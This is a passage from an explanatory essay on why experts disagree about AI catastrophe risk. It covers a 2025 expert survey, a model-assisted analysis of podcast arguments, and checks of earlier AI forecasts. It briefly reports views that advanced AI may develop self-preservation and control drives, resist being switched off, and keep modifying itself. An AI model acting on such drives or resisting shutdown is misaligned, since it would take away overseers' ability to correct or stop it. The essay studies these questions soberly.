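Such a difference can persist even when both groups see a lot of the same evidence. Suppose they saw something they agreed was ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that was not. The worried group's median would rise from 20 to 71 percent, and the sceptics' from 0.12 to about 1.2 percent. Both groups' odds would have risen tenfold, so they would still differ by a factor of about 200.

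### Does knowing the arguments make people worried?

Sceptics might give low estimates because they have never encountered the main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts to look for evidence of this. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth responded.

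Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also said how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field had based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The survey did not produce another average p(doom).

The answers formed two clusters. People with an "AI as controllable tool" view tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People with an "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters overlapped on policy. Among all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent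 must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent could reasonably think it deserves concern and also think that people who put it at 50 percent overstate it.

Knowledge of safety ideas was patchy. Only 21 percent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, meaning the idea that preserving themselves and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different final goals. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. This difference looks larger, but the 15 percent is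 only about four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety and to take jobs where everyone uses its vocabulary. People who can explain astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that is little evidence that astrology works.

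A small group of safety researchers could produce much of the correlation. Suppose a sample includes ten safety researchers, who all know a term and are all worried, and 100 other experts, of whom 20 know the term. Among these other experts, knowing the term is unrelated to worry: 40 percent are worried whether they know it or not. But in the whole sample, 60 percent of those who know the term are worried, compared with 40 percent of those who don't. The correlation is about 0.18, close to the one Field found.

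Field also ran a small experiment, which avoids this problem. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people took part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. They spent less than five minutes reading, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of longer study.

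The forecasting tournament and the later collaboration are better evidence on that point. The sceptics in both spent weeks or months hearing the case for concern from people who knew it well, and most kept their low estimates. Unfamiliarity with the case therefore does not explain those estimates, though it may explain why some other researchers have never worried about AI.

### Which premises divide the two sides

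*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasons that people give in public, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme with many guests from AI. The paper was first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026.

Two language models independently divided each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. A third model compared their work with the source and produced a final version. The models sorted premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of premises and conclusions and had no reservations about 196.

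The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They then picked out the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements. People mention some types of premise more often than others, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises.

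| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Beliefs about causes and forecasts made up two thirds of the root disagreements. In one pair, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control impossible, expects systems to keep changing themselves until one mistake is fatal. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now.

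In terms of a threshold model, the optimists and pessimists disagree about both how hard alignment is and how much time there is to work on it. Their main arguments also resemble the views in Field's two clusters. Optimists tended to argue that people design AI and so can leave out dangerous drives, while pessimists tended to argue that such drives emerge without anyone intending them.

The method is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample of experts and may not give their real reasons, and because it relies on models to identify which disagreements were basic. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, which could hide a moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recovered many unstated values, and that the forecasting collaboration, where people had months to make their values explicit, also found mainly causal and predictive disagreements.

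### Forecasts that people can already check

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but some shorter-term forecasts by the same groups can now be checked. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the tournament questions settled by then, the two groups were about equally accurate.

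The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also underestimated progress in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

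Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that one group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly right. Three quarters of that group saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. By contrast, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on such tests exceeded the near-term expectations of most members of the institute's panel. By spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

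Someone who is right about the speed of progress may still be wrong about alignment, but faster progress leaves less time to solve it. The panel's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high if progress is rapid. Sceptics whose low estimates depend on slow progress should therefore have raised them by now, while those who expect alignment to be easy at any speed have much less reason to.
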